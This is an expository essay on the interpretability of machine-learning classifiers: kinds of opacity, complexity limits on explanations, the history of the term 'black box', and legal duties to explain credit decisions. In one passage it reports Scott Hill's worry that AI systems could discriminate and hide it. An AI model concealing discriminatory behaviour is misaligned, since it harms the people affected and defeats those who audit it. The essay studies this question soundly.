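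Both definitions depend on who is trying to understand the program. A new employee may not understand a program that its developer knows well, and a program may be essentially opaque to every human but not to a creature with a far better memory. Whether a network is essentially opaque therefore depends on human limits as much as on the network itself.

Whether a process is essentially opaque also depends heavily on which of its elements count as relevant. If every step counts, essential opacity is common and often harmless. Adding up a billion numbers takes 999,999,999 additions, and a person who spent ten seconds checking each one would need about 950 years of eight-hour days. Yet anyone who can add understands what the computer is doing. In contrast, the small digit recogniser that Burrell studied needs only 10,250 multiplications to recognise one digit. A person could do these by hand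 in less than four working days at the same speed, but would still not know what the 25 hidden units were for.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel criticises Humphreys on similar grounds in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Humphreys sometimes describes opaque processes as too fast for people to follow, but Creel points out that a program can keep a log for people to read afterwards. She adds that following the steps from one input to one output may reveal very little about the rest of a program, for instance if that input only produces an error message.

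Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A program has functional transparency if people can know which algorithm it carries out, structural transparency if they can know how its code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency if they can know what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. A program can have one of these without the others. Cosmologists knew which model two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to compute, but they found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. People also can't tell from reading the code that a cosmic ray has changed a stored number in the computer of a balloon-borne telescope.

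The developers of a trained network usually lack functional transparency, because they know how the learning algorithm works but not what rule it has produced. Creel's account describes this difficulty better than Humphreys's does and makes it look less permanent. For example, Nanda and colleagues identified the algorithm their network used for modular addition without checking every multiplication.

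Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity, one of which is permanent by definition. Opacity is shallow if a bank could explain its decision but doesn't tell the applicant, standard if the bank's experts don't know the explanation either, and deep if they couldn't possibly know it. His deep cases concern what a set of data might reveal. Hospitals that shared chest X-rays for research had little reason to think that a network could identify a patient's race from them. Nobody can predict what future methods will reveal in the same images, or what someone could learn by combining the images with other records. Müller concludes that people can't give properly informed consent to such uses of their data.

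He is right that no expert can list every future discovery, but his argument is about privacy. Inventing a new way to analyse data doesn't change the rule inside a finished classifier, so deep opacity in this sense doesn't put the rule beyond comprehension. The irreducible training opacity that Stein and Raidl suspect doesn't either, because it concerns how a rule came about.

### Explanations that take too long to find

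A rule might have a good explanation that no computer could find in a reasonable time. To prove anything about this, computer scientists need an exact definition of an explanation. One popular choice is the sufficient reason, a set of an input's values that guarantees the classifier's answer whatever the other values are. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any value from it would end that guarantee. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) introduced minimal sufficient reasons as "PI-explanations", and *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) gave them their present name.

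The three-email spam filter has weights of (2, −1, −1) for "click", "dollar" and "meeting" and blocks an email if the total is above 0. An email that contains only "click" has a total of 2. That it contains "click" but not "dollar" is a sufficient reason to block it, because adding "meeting" would lower the total only to 1. That it contains "click" but not "meeting" is also sufficient. Containing "click" isn't sufficient by itself, since an email with all three words has a total of 0. The decision tree trained on the same emails blocks any email that contains "click".

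*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, a 2020 survey, shows how an auditor can use such reasons to look for bias. If every minimal sufficient reason for rejecting an applicant includes a protected feature such as sex, the decision depended on that feature. If only some of them do, the decision wasn't biased, but the classifier is guaranteed to make a biased decision about somebody else.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how long it takes to answer four questions about a classifier whose features and outputs are all yes or no.

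| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the answer? | quick | quick | hard |
| Do these values fix the answer? | quick | quick | hard |
| What is the smallest set of values that fixes the answer? | hard | quick | harder still |
| How many of the inputs with these values get a "yes"? | quick | hard | hard |

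A method is "quick" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A question is "hard" if, under the standard assumptions of complexity theory, no method answers it quickly in every case. The question about the smallest set is NP-complete for trees and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks. Under the same assumptions, this question would remain hard for networks even if a computer could answer every NP-complete question instantly.

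The second and third rows show where the difficulty comes from. To check whether some values fix a perceptron's answer, a computer can set every other feature to the value that counts most against that answer and calculate one total. For a tree, it can check whether all the branches that match the values end in the same category. No such shortcut works for networks in general, so the computer may have to try every combination of the remaining features, of which there are more than a billion for just 30 features.

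Finding the smallest set of values also requires searching through possible sets. This is easy for a perceptron, because the computer can rank the values by how much each contributes to the total and take them from the top. For a tree, the computer can check each set quickly, but there are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 values out of 50. For a network, the search is similar, but each check may also be hard.

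These results support the common belief that networks are harder to explain than trees or linear models, but they don't settle whether trees or linear models are easier. Barceló and colleagues also compared networks of different depths on the question about the smallest change. By limiting the precision of the weights and making one further assumption, they proved that networks with 6 layers are easier to explain than networks with 36.

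People might accept a reason that fixes the answer most of the time. In the three-word filter, an email containing "click" is blocked in three of the four possible cases, so "click" alone fixes the answer with 75% probability if the other words are random. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) shows that finding a small set of this kind is also hard in general. A computer can estimate the probability for any one set by trying random examples. Even with these estimates, no quick method can guarantee a set close to the smallest size, even if "close" allows it to be larger by a factor that grows almost as fast as the number of features. The problem is easier for decision trees, according to *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021).

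These are all worst-case results. They show that any quick method must fail on some classifiers, but it may still work on a particular one, such as a classifier a hospital has bought. Barceló and colleagues make this point themselves and show with an example how a small restriction can help. Counting the inputs that a perceptron classifies as "yes" is hard in general, but it can be done quickly if the weights are whole numbers of moderate size. A good estimate of the count can always be computed quickly.

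Wäldchen and colleagues also note that people rarely need the smallest reason. For a tree, a computer can start with all the values and remove them one at a time, putting a value back whenever the others no longer determine the answer. This quickly produces a minimal reason, which may be a little longer than the smallest one. This method works less well for networks, because each check may be hard. When nothing is known about the form of a rule, finding even one minimal reason is NP-hard, according to *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023).

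Researchers who look for circuits in language models also use approximations. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. The method can be fairly quick because it infers a circuit from estimated links between units and doesn't solve any of these hard problems exactly.

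The biggest gap in the argument is that what is hard for a computer may be easy for a person, and vice versa. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) considers nine kinds of question that are tractable for decision trees but NP-hard for random forests, boosted trees, networks and decision lists. The three-rule list for predicting arrests in Broward County is a decision list. A person can understand it in a minute, and the hardness matters only when lists get long. The formula 4x(1 − x), applied ten times, is easy for a computer but hard for a person.

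### Summaries that leave something out

Even with unlimited time, there might be no short explanation to find. Søgaard compares explaining a network with summarising *The Lord of the Rings*. A one-page summary has to leave out a lot, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. He suggests that researchers look for the explanation that minimises

(disagreement with the network) + λ × (length of the explanation)

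where λ sets how much they value brevity. For some networks, they can have nearly everything. "Add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" is a very short account of a network with 512 hidden units, and it gives the right output for almost every pair of numbers.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves that an explanation of a rule sometimes can't be both simple and fully accurate. Rao measures a rule's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. An explanation much simpler than the rule must give a different answer for at least one input. If it always gave the same answers, it would itself be a program for the rule, so the rule couldn't be more complex than the explanation.

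A rule that takes many bits to describe exactly may have a short description that is almost always right. Suppose an email filter with a dictionary of 1,899 words blocks every email that contains "click", except for one particular combination of "click" with other words. That combination was chosen by tossing a coin for each of the other 1,898 words. An exact description has to include the result of every toss, which normally takes about 1,898 bits. The description "block it if it contains 'click'" is much shorter and is wrong for only one of the 2^1,899 possible combinations of words.

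Rao also argues that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow and negligible error. The theorem about a single input isn't enough to support that conclusion, since the filter with one exception has a one-line explanation whose error is negligible by any practical standard. A regulator would need to know how often, and for whom, the summary of a real system goes wrong.

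Rao also has a result about smooth functions, whose output changes only a little when the inputs change a little. One can describe such a function by dividing each input's range into ten parts and listing a value for every combination, which takes 100 entries for two inputs and 10²⁰ for twenty. Rao argues that this kind of growth is unavoidable and helps explain why models with many inputs are hard to interpret. But a weighted sum of twenty inputs is also smooth, and twenty weights describe it exactly, so the length of the table is a problem only for rules that have no better description.

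Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the model performs. Apart from small terms and a constant, their inequality is

(surprise at the right answer) + (length of the explanation) ≥ (complexity of the right answer, given the input)

with everything in bits. The surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so it is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the input. Suppose a good reply to some prompt has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's surprise is 1,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to that prompt then needs roughly 9,000 bits, or about 1,300 characters of plain text. An explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the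 longest explanation for any single prompt.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that a model that does well on a complex task cannot have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. They recommend that regulators assume explanations of AI will always be incomplete. But they can't measure how complex a real task is. They infer that no short program writes good text from the fact that no program wrote it well before large language models. They also leave open how short a mostly faithful explanation can be, though that case matters most in practice.

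For classifiers, the inequality requires very little of an explanation. The right answer for a spam filter is one bit, and naming one of 1,000 categories takes about ten. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, "spam, with probability 0.93" can be a faithful explanation of how a filter handles one email, because anyone can reconstruct the output from it. That would not satisfy someone who asked why the filter had blocked their email. Suzuki and Wang note that their argument can also cover a model's internal states if these count as part of the output. A complete explanation would then have to describe much more than a category.

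Length is also an imperfect measure of how hard something is to understand. Suzuki and Wang assume that nobody can interpret an excessively long explanation, whatever it contains. But people easily understand a telephone directory, which is very long and has few patterns that would shorten it, because each entry makes sense without the others. A short, complete description can also be useless. Because AlphaZero trained on its own games, the rules of chess, the training program and a starting value for its random numbers determine, in principle, the whole network. Together they form a fairly compact description of everything the network does, but no grandmaster could learn any of AlphaZero's chess ideas from them.

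A network's weights are one complete description of its rule. At 16 bits each, the 8 billion weights of Llama 3 8B take up as much space as about 2.7 billion words of plain text. Reading that much text would take one person about 60 years at eight hours a day. A much shorter description may exist, and researchers who fail to find one can't conclude that there isn't one, because there is no general method for computing the shortest program for a rule.

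### Concepts that people may lack

According to Ratti, Alvarado and Humphreys asked in 2017 whether some representations inside networks might be "permanently unknowable". The question is hard to answer because a rule can look hopelessly complicated to someone who lacks one simple idea.

For example, suppose a classifier receives 101 yes-or-no answers and returns "yes" if at least 51 of them are yes. If all 101 are yes, any 51 of them fix the result and no 50 do, so every set of 51 is a minimal sufficient reason. The number of these sets is

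101! / (51! × 50!) ≈ 2 × 10²⁹

A classifier might learn to answer yes when more than half of its 101 yes-or-no inputs are yes. One way to write out this rule is to list every set of 51 inputs that would be enough for a yes, but a computer listing a billion sets per second would take more than six trillion years. A decision tree for the same rule would have about 4 × 10²⁹ leaves. Yet the phrase "more than half" states the rule completely, and a child who can count can apply it.

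Other ways of writing the rule are also manageable. A perceptron needs only 101 weights of 1 and a threshold of 50. The tree needs only 2,601 questions if branches with the same numbers of yes and no answers can rejoin. More generally, *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) describes a "complete reason", a single formula that encodes all the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision and may be short even when there are exponentially many of them. Explaining a decision takes even less if a little uncertainty is acceptable, since any 16 yes answers produce a majority about 96% of the time when the other answers are coin tosses.

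An investigator with no concept of counting could spend a lifetime collecting sufficient reasons for the outputs of a classifier that counts, and decide that its rule was beyond human comprehension. Researchers had a milder version of this problem with networks that multiply modulo a prime, which looked messy until someone reordered the numbers. So the fact that a rule looks incomprehensible today is weak evidence that it always will.

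The example is favourable, though, because it started from a concept people already have, "more than half". There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ ways to answer 101 yes-or-no questions, and a rule could assign each of them a category at random. Almost every possible rule has no description much shorter than the full list of these assignments. No network could store such a rule either, since even the weights of Llama 3 8B hold only about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits. The rules that networks learn must therefore have far more structure than a typical rule, but people may not be able to learn the concepts needed to describe that structure.

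Scientists seldom need a complete description of something to say they understand it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and physicists explain its pressure without following any of them. They assume that the molecules take up no space and don't attract one another, which is false but gives very accurate results under ordinary conditions. An explanation of a network could also be deliberately inexact. The main difficulty is that developers often don't know which inputs will make such an explanation fail, whereas physicists know roughly when their simplification fails, such as at very high pressures.

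People can also learn new concepts, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves may have begun to do so. This may not always be possible. For example, nobody is likely to learn to recognise a feature by eye if it combines thousands of differences in brightness that are too faint to see. But someone who knows what a feature measures and when it is reliable can use it without perceiving it, just as astronomers use instruments and theories to learn from radio waves they can't see.

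A rule can also be partly comprehensible. Creel argues that partial transparency is often enough for a particular purpose, such as finding a fault. Ratti points out that a network's internal features are only one part of a system, and that people chose the system's data, goals and measures of success. Doboszewski and Elder describe an argument by the philosopher Meskhidze that cosmologists gain understanding from machine-learning models when they use the models alongside simulations built on known physics. Similarly, a doctor who learns that an X-ray classifier responds partly to how staff took the picture understands something important about it, even if nobody can yet describe what else it uses.

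## What the term "black box" gets right and wrong

Engineers originally used "black box" for a device whose inside they couldn't see or chose to ignore, so they described it only by its inputs and outputs. In this sense, the name doesn't fit well for a rule that people partly understand. People disagree about whether trained classifiers are black boxes in this sense. The disagreement matters in practice because someone who pictures a sealed box will look for a way to open it, which may not be what the situation needs.

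### From radar sets to credit scores

The historian Peter Galison traces the term's popularity to the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which worked on radar during the Second World War. Its amplifiers, receivers and filters came in black-speckled cases, and an engineer could connect one to another knowing only what each did to a signal. The idea goes back at least to 1921, when Franz Breisig described certain electrical circuits by their voltage equations, without regard to what was inside.

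W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to black boxes. He imagined a sealed device from an alien source, with switches and dials. The experimenter flips the switches, records what happens and looks for regularities. Ashby held that this record contains everything anyone can learn about a black box.

A record of inputs and outputs can't settle how the box works. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that indefinitely many internal arrangements of an electrical network can produce the same outward behaviour. For example, if someone sealed the three-word spam filter in a case with a switch for each word, eight tests would reveal its answer to every combination of words. But the perceptron with weights of (3, −1, 0) gives the same eight answers as the decision tree that checks only for "click", so no test from outside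 could show which of the two was in the case.

In 1961 the mathematician Norbert Wiener contrasted black boxes with "white boxes", which are built to a known plan. Ashby doubted that anything is a completely white box. Even a bicycle is a black box to someone asking about the forces between its atoms. In this sense, the term describes how much a particular observer knows about a thing, so the same thing can be a black box to one person and not to another.

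Programmers applied the term to ordinary software long before machine learning became common. An essay in Eurozine collects early examples. In 1964 the novelist Stanisław Lem predicted "very large black boxes" whose structure nobody would understand. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of a 1976 book to "incomprehensible programs", which teams had built over many years and whose original programmers had mostly left. In 2008, The New York Times reported that a leading program in the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, had become a black box to its own developers. One of them, Chris Volinsky, later confirmed this to the essayist and said the final version combined more than 800 models.

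The sociologist Bruno Latour used "blackboxing" to describe how a technology's success hides its inner workings, because people look only at the inputs and outputs of a machine that runs well. SpamAssassin's scores are public, yet most people whose mail it sorts have never looked at them because they have no reason to. Developers do something similar when they accept a classifier based on its test results.

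In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale was mainly concerned with companies that keep their methods secret, especially in internet search, finance and the scoring of people's reputations. He also used "black box" in the sense of a recording device, since these companies collect data about people who can't find out what happens to it. He compared this to a one-way mirror.

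By 2015, "black box" could mean a sealed case, a machine that nobody bothers to examine, a trade secret, or a program too complicated to follow. In 2016, Burrell separated some of these meanings by distinguishing opacity caused by secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the mismatch between machine-learning algorithms and human reasoning.

### An open box that nobody understands

Andreas Matthias thought the structure of neural networks makes them black boxes, which people can study only by testing them. In *Bigger than a Blackbox*, a column for the website of Communications of the ACM, Robin Hill instead calls deep learning a "number-crunching white box", because the weights and connections are all in the working program.

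Hill thinks networks seem mysterious because people expect the hidden units to match features they would name themselves. A person asked how to recognise a dog might mention a wet nose, ears and fur, but there is no particular reason for a network to use these features, and people may not use them either. They may instead be responding to the animal's gait or the tilt of its head. Hill points out that people in the West once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, but people today would be astonished to find those four in a network's units.

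The evidence from deciphered networks counts against Matthias on this point. Zhong and colleagues found out which method of addition each of their networks used by examining the networks' internal calculations. They could not have learned this from correct answers alone, and nobody can examine the inside of Ashby's sealed device.

But Hill's statement that "we know exactly how deep learning works" is true only of the training procedure. Burrell had every weight of the small digit recogniser and still couldn't say what its hidden units were for. Such a network isn't a white box by Wiener's definition either, because its developers plan the layers and the training but not the weights.

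Hill also goes too far in calling the search for meaningful units misguided, since researchers have found units that respond to edges in photographs and to opening quotation marks in computer code. But Hill is right to warn against expecting the features a person would use. Nanda and colleagues' network added numbers by using rotations around a circle, so anyone searching it for the carried digits of school arithmetic would have found none.

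It helps to ask separately whether a person can see how a system works and whether that person understands it.

| System | Person | Can see the workings? | Understands the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | a defendant | no | no |
| COMPAS | its developers | yes | probably |
| deep network | its developers | yes | only in part |
| three-rule list for predicting arrests | anyone who reads it | yes | yes |

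People use "black box" both for models that are kept secret and for models that are hard to understand. Defendants can't see how COMPAS scores them because the company keeps its formula secret, and a court could help them by ordering the company to publish it. The developers of a deep network already have its weights and still find it hard to interpret, so publishing the weights wouldn't help them.

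### Where the box begins and ends

Social scientists have a different complaint, that the term suggests a single object with a clear edge. The media scholar Taina Bucher titled an essay on algorithms *Neither Black nor Box*. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford describe an algorithmic system as an "assemblage of human and non-human actors", and the anthropologist Nick Seaver studies such systems as loose networks of people, habits and machines.

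A loan decision shows what they mean. Suppose a classifier gives an applicant an 88% chance of repaying. The bank will earn €100 if she repays and expects to lose €500 if she doesn't, so on average it gains

0.88 × €100 − 0.12 × €500 = €28

and lends her the money. If the bank's managers expect to lose €900 instead, the same sum comes to −€20, and they turn her down. Someone who had deciphered every weight in the classifier would not find the reason for that refusal, because it lies in the managers' estimate of the loss.

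People also choose the labels. The models for Broward County predict whether police will arrest someone again, which isn't the same as whether that person will commit a crime. An engineer who found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia network would still have had to ask the doctors where it came from.

Kevin Hamilton, an artist and researcher, writes in The Hedgehog Review that the "black box" metaphor lets users imagine themselves outside the system. His example is a Facebook user who learns that an algorithm selects the posts in her feed. She changes her settings, tries to outwit the algorithm, and feels that she has taken control. But the company can design for users who do this, so her efforts may become part of the system too.

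These are good reasons to look beyond the classifier when a decision goes wrong, but they don't make the classifier easier to understand. Burrell's digit recogniser had no managers, customers or commercial interests around it, and it was still hard to understand. In Ashby's account, the size of the box can also vary, because the observer decides what counts as an input and an output. An engineer can treat the network as the box, while a regulator investigating unfair refusals can treat the whole bank as the box. Problems arise when one of them studies only the network but draws conclusions about the bank.

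### When understanding is only a means

The philosopher Maya Krishnan disputes that there is a black box problem. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a proposed technical definition captures the right thing.

The apartment-price experiments give this complaint some support. Seeing a simple model's weights made people better at predicting its outputs but worse at correcting one of its mistakes. Whether this made the model "more interpretable" depends on which ability the term refers to.

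Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. On this view, talk of a "black box problem" treats the lack of one possible solution, interpretability, as the problem itself, and other solutions get less attention. For example, a lender can look for discrimination by comparing refusals and repayments across groups of applicants, without knowing how its classifier works.

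Engineers have long made systems safer without fully understanding them. According to the Eurozine essay, aircraft makers have separate teams write different software for the same critical task, some of it for different hardware. If one of three systems produces a different output from the other two, their shared output overrides it. If each system is wrong in one case in 1,000 and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together in about three cases in a million.

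Learned rules are hard to make independent, because models trained on the same data can share its faults. In the pneumonia project, a vote among the three kinds of model would probably have sent asthma patients home.

Robin Berjon, in *Fear the Black Box*, points out that a clinical trial can show that a treatment is safe and effective before anyone has a good explanation of why it works, and proposes equally thorough trials for algorithms that affect people's lives. A trial might have caught the asthma problem that the test set could not. But doctors would have had to treat patients according to the model, and some of those with asthma would have become much sicker at home, so trials shouldn't be the only safeguard.

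In 2022, F. T. H. Lo proposed that outsiders inspect the training process instead of trying to interpret the trained model. Lo sees a surprising advantage in opacity. A company can hide its intentions in the code of a large conventional system, because the programmers usually understand it far better than the users do, whereas a network's weights are obscure even to the people who trained it. The training code is also fairly short and relies heavily on standard libraries, and developers usually train a model on different machines from the ones that later run it. Lo concludes that a small team of auditors could examine the data, how developers cleaned it, the model's design and its predictions, and that companies would find it harder to refuse on grounds of trade secrecy.

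Such audits would be useful, particularly for finding groups that are missing from the data. But an auditor has to recognise which details matter. The organisers of the PASCAL VOC contest had all the horse pictures and didn't notice the copyright tags for years. Lo probably also underestimates the advantage of insiders, who can keep every record of training and run as many experiments on the model as they like. Companies may also guard their data as closely as their code.

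Lo thinks models that people can follow offer little gain, because in theory someone could write them by hand. The soybean project is a counterexample, since an expert there replaced his own rules with ones a computer had learned. An expert can fail to write a rule that is easy enough to use once a computer has found it.

Krishnan's critics also describe purposes for which an explanation is hard to replace. Vaassen argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) that opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions can interfere with people's ability to direct their own lives. A woman who doesn't know why a bank refused her a loan can't tell whether to pay off a debt, wait a year or try elsewhere. Statistics showing that the bank treats men and women alike won't help her decide. In court, reasons are arguably part of what makes a decision legitimate, so a correct verdict without them would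 still be defective.

Walmsley (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency*, suggests that when nobody can explain how a system reached a decision, the ability to challenge that decision may be an acceptable substitute. This is a sensible fallback, especially if a human reviewer then reconsiders the case from the beginning. But people who don't know which facts counted against them will struggle to tell the reviewer what to look at.

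Krishnan's advice to name the goal first is sound. It works best for goals that people can measure from outside the model, such as equal error rates, and less well for faults that nobody has thought of, because nobody knows what to measure.

### The box as an excuse

In *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025), an essay for Tech Policy Press, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio accuses AI companies of using the term "black box" to make their products seem more mysterious than they are. Nobody can fully explain how a large network arrived at its internal connections. But the companies know which data they selected, what standards they applied to it and what hidden instructions they add to a user's request, and they could publish all of this. Salvaggio calls outsiders' ignorance of a company's rules "just a policy decision."

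Salvaggio's description of language models is too simple. He says that they link likely words, and that whatever is most common in the training data will be most common in the output. This leaves out internal steps like those Lindsey and colleagues traced, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. But his point about disclosure doesn't depend on that description. A company can honestly say that it doesn't understand its network and still owe the public an account of everything it chose, including, as Rudin would add, the choice to use an opaque model at all.

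*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, became an important test of how much a company has to explain about an automated credit assessment. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because such an assessment found her creditworthiness insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet, which calculated the score, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

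That answer was nearly useless to her, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company weights three factors equally and requires an average of 65 points. An applicant gets 80 for her age, 70 for her income and 30 for her address, for an average of 60. "Equal weighting" describes the formula accurately, but she can't learn from it that her address was the problem, or that she would have passed with 45 points for it.

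An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data protection law. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had done enough, although it had told the customer nothing more. The customer went to court again. An expert advised the judges that she needed to see her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

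The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). It may be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Simply handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company believes the explanation contains trade secrets, it must show them to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests. Austria can't keep a rule that normally lets trade secrets override the customer's right to an explanation.

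The judges ruled that a company may not keep its formula from everyone, and that it may not satisfy its duty by sending a customer a page of mathematics. A scoring company also can't always avoid that duty by saying that somebody else made the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the same court ruled in 2023 that a credit score is an automated decision in its own right if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

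A company can often follow the suggestion about changed data without opening its model, by re-entering the applicant's details with a different address and comparing the results. Finding the *smallest* change that would reverse a decision can be very hard in the worst case for a network with hidden layers, but trying a few realistic changes is easy. The "actually applied" requirement is harder to meet. A lender that sends customers a list of "most important" features from SHAP or LIME would presumably need evidence that the list matches what its model does, since the two can differ.

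In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, issued guidance on complex algorithms. According to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), the guidance said lenders could not use black-box models that prevented them from accurately identifying those reasons. The CFPB withdrew this guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, on 12 May 2025.

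The withdrawal removed a clear warning to lenders, but it didn't repeal the Act. Under another Bureau circular, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders that choose a reason from the checklist on an official sample form comply only if the reason is specific and was a principal reason for the refusal. The National Consumer Law Center's online library marks the 2022 guidance as withdrawn, but not the 2023 circular. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires landlords, employers and insurers, as well as lenders, to send a notice if they turn someone down because of a consumer report.

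In the invented example, an American lender could write that the applicant's address was the main reason for refusing her, if that reason was lawful and accurate. Under the European ruling, she could also expect to learn how the company had used her address. Neither system requires anyone to explain every weight in a model. Both allow opaque models, but a lender that can't find out why it refused a particular person has a legal problem as well as a technical one.

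### Whether people are any more transparent

Many writers reply to complaints about black boxes by noting that the human brain is opaque too. Søgaard imagines a doctor whose sleep apnea patients have all, by coincidence, had bushy eyebrows. A new patient with bushy eyebrows comes in with breathing trouble at night, and she diagnoses sleep apnea. The patient suspects that his eyebrows influenced her. She may not know whether they did, and she may not remember the earlier patients.

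Søgaard notes that someone could print out every step of a network's calculation, and that developers who kept the records could also recover its training history. Nobody can do either for a human doctor. He concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people, though there may be other reasons to prefer a human.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that critics hold machines to a double standard. People often construct the reasons for their decisions afterwards. Even a judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent to support it. In 2018 a British House of Lords committee nevertheless proposed delaying some uses of deep networks until they could supply "full and satisfactory" explanations.

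Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of algorithms should resemble the ones people give each other. They borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to explain behaviour: by physics, by how a thing's parts work together, or by beliefs and desires. Saying that a woman stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house explains her behaviour better than a list of her brain states would. They accept that people should have some right to an explanation, but see no reason for it to cover the machine's inner workings when nobody asks judges to explain their own.

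Explanations at this level are easy to fake, however. The Eurozine essay describes a program that identifies birds in photographs and gives reasons, for example that a bird is a Kentucky warbler because it is yellow with a black cheek patch and a black crown. One system identifies the bird and another then picks a suitable description, so the reasons aren't an account of how the program recognised the warbler. Even if the first system had relied on a copyright tag, the second could still have mentioned the black crown.

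Zerilli and colleagues could answer that people do the same. Berjon replies that a doctor's reasons are useful even though they don't trace the firing of her neurons. She can set out steps for a colleague to repeat, and the colleague can show her where she went wrong. Berjon concludes that medical reasoning isn't a black box, which is too strong, since the steps the doctor reports may not be what led her to the diagnosis. But a colleague can check whether the symptoms support sleep apnea without knowing whether the eyebrows played a part. The doctor can also lose her licence, which gives her a motive to check for herself.

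In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally transparent, but argues that they are opaque in different ways. Human minds evolved slowly and are fairly similar, so people have a good idea of what other people's hidden thinking might lead to. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. Hill worries that they could find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. He would drop the demand for a higher standard for AI if there were only one kind of AI and people had watched it behave predictably for a long time.

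The image classifiers made mistakes that people would not make. A tired person might mistake a horse for a cow, but nobody would call a sports car a horse because of a copyright tag. People know roughly how other people go wrong, so they know which human mistakes to check for. Hill perhaps exaggerates how uniform human judgement is, since two judges can treat similar defendants quite differently. But a single classifier may repeat the same mistake in every hospital or bank that uses it.

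One large advantage of classifiers over doctors is that people can experiment on them. An investigator can give a classifier the same patient's picture with and without bushy eyebrows a thousand times. Nobody can test a doctor this way, because the doctor would remember the earlier trials and might try to look fair. This is a strong argument for running such tests, and it weakens a company's claim that it can refuse them because doctors are opaque too.

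The comparison with human minds also gives no reason to stop calling networks black boxes, because people have applied the idea to minds for almost as long as to machines. In a 1944 letter to Wiener, the psychologist Edwin Boring described the brain as "a mysterious box with binding posts and knobs on it".

### The case for keeping the term

Most people who deal with a classifier see only its inputs and outputs, like Ashby's experimenter. An applicant fills in a form and gets a refusal. The clerk who passes it on may have seen hundreds of forms and refusals but know nothing else about the system. Even the developers, who can open the model's file, usually decide whether to release it by looking at its answers on a test set. The term "black box" describes this situation accurately, and people can understand the term without knowing what a weight is.

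The term also carries a useful warning that "complex" and "opaque" lack. Someone who knows a system only by its answers has no direct evidence about untested cases and can't be sure why it got the others right. A hospital manager who hears that a new X-ray classifier is a black box has reason to ask where the test images came from. If it were called a white box because all its weights are available, the manager might reasonably assume that somebody had read them and found them sensible. That would be false for a large network, because even researchers with full access and specially built tools have explained only fragments of one.

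A neural network need not remain a black box. Researchers have studied the inner workings of some small ones and learned a good deal about them. People who use the term should also say to whom the system is a black box, and why. Dun & Bradstreet's score was a black box to the customer because the company withheld the details, which a court could order it to disclose. If even the engineers who trained a network can't explain it, they have no explanation to disclose, but a court can still ask why they chose that network for the job.
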